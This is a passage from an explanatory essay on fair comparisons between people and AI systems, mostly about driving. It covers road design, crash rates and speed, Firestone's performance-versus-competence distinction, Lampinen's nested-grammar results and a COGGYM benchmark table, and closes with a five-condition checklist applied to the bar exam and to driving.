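Roads also favour human senses, because engineers have spent more than a century adapting cars, signs, lane markings and traffic rules to what people can see, remember and do with their hands and feet. The forum post *Humans can drive cars* describes a child's puzzlement that adults who drop things and bump into furniture can keep a fast car on a narrow road. It explains this partly by the steering wheel, which tolerates clumsiness because it is very good for small corrections.

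Even a skilled person's ability depends on the controls. Another commenter had learned to use a hand clutch on a motorcycle and found that the skill did not carry over at all to a foot clutch.

The first motorists were experienced adults, but they had not grown up around cars, and many of them made mistakes that would now lead a self-driving team to redesign its software. A modern teenager with 20 hours of practice benefits from what people learned from such mistakes, as well as from childhood experience. A fair account of how quickly people learn to drive would include this help, although a machine that learns on the same roads also benefits from much of it.

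Roads designed for people lower a machine's score when it has to interpret visual signals. A traffic light could transmit its colour to cars by radio, but on most roads a car has to find a small coloured light in a camera image. Driving is much easier for a machine when engineers build the route around it, as they do for driverless airport shuttles.

Speed complicates the comparison of crash rates. A commenter on *Humans can drive cars* suggests that people drive about as fast as they can manage, and that if they were more competent, they would speed up until driving was as demanding as before. If so, the human crash rate reflects how much risk people accept as well as how skilful they are, and a robotaxi could have a lower one just by driving more cautiously. Crashes per mile don't measure the time passengers lose when the driver is cautious.

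Speed limits also hide some of a machine's possible advantages. Road authorities set them with human drivers in mind, so a car with superhuman reactions can use them to avoid crashes but not to drive legally at twice the speed.

### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes what a system knows or can do (competence) from what it shows in a particular test (performance). A good driver who speaks neither English nor Welsh can't pass the British theory test without learning one of them, but it would be wrong to infer that the person can't drive.

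Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers can give machines the limits that people have, give people the limits that machines have, or design a different version of the task to suit each. For example, image-recognition programs report familiar objects in some images that look like noise to people. The program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person is free to call the image meaningless. When researchers made people choose from the program's labels, they tended to pick the same label as the program.

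Hong and colleagues took Firestone's second approach by having people explore rooms using the same list of actions as the models. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the third approach, since it gives people pictures and models text.

The distinction is harder to apply to driving. If a test is meant to measure Astra's intelligence, slow controls and missing resets may hide its competence. But if the test is meant to measure whether Astra can drive, coping with them is part of the competence, because drivers have to make decisions while traffic keeps moving and can't undo a collision.

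Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* that Firestone's distinction also applies to language tasks. Earlier researchers had tested people and language models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses. In a simple example, "The pilot that the doctors admire sings", the verb "sings" has to agree with "pilot", not the nearer "doctors". People seemed to handle complicated versions more reliably than the models did.

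However, the people had instructions and training before the test, but the models had no preparation. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with much less material than the human training, the models outperformed the people and also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

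The two groups had prepared differently, and the earlier comparison had treated this as a difference in ability. Human learner drivers have a similar advantage over the models in DrivingBench, because an instructor can correct them in the middle of a turn, while the models received only a standard request to reflect after each failure.

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to systematically match the instructions given to people and models. It converts 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers into a common format, in which one file for each experiment produces both the web page that people use and the prompt that a model receives. A researcher checks the result against the original, and the whole conversion takes about an hour.

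The researchers then gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, and measured how closely the models' average answers followed people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The reliability figures show how closely people's answers agree when the researchers split the participants into two groups.

| Experiments with | Best model's match with people | Reliability of people's answers |
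|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Models and people evidently still differ under matched conditions. Models have also improved much more slowly on these experiments than on tests of science, mathematics and coding. But the score measures how closely models resemble people. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as who deserves the blame when several people contributed to an accident, so a model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily worse. The low figure for video may still matter for driving, since a driver has to predict what other people will do from what they see.

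### A checklist for exams and driving

Before comparing a person with a machine, it is worth checking five conditions.

| Condition | Bar exam | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Information: does each side get what it needs in a form it can use? | Mostly. Both read the same questions, though a model may have seen some of them during training. | Often not. A person looks through the windscreen, a robotaxi uses several kinds of sensor, and the models in DrivingBench had still images. |
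| Time: does the task wait? | The question does not change, but the clock limits human candidates. | Traffic waits for nobody, although a simulator can. |
| Practice: what has each side learned, and how many attempts does it get? | A candidate has studied law for years. A model has read trillions of words, few of them about law. | A learner has a childhood and dozens of hours at the wheel. A robotaxi's software has millions of hours of driving. |
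| Instructions: has each side learned how to take this test? | Candidates practise on old papers. GPT-4's accuracy varied with the prompt. | Learners have an instructor. DrivingBench's instructions misstated how long a turn takes. |
| Scoring: what counts as success, and compared with whom? | A pass mark, or a percentile that depends on the group of candidates. | A driving test, crashes per mile, a finished course or the ability to drive anywhere. |

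The bar exam meets the first condition much better than most driving comparisons do. It is weaker on time, since a model can write hundreds of words while a person reads the question. For driving, the scoring row is the most confusing, because a robotaxi can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

The time row would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could have learner drivers and a language model drive the same route twice in the same simulated car, with the same camera view and controls. The traffic would pause between decisions on one drive and keep moving on the other. If the model matched the learners only when the traffic paused, its main problem would be speed. If it did much worse on both drives, faster responses alone would not make it a competent driver.
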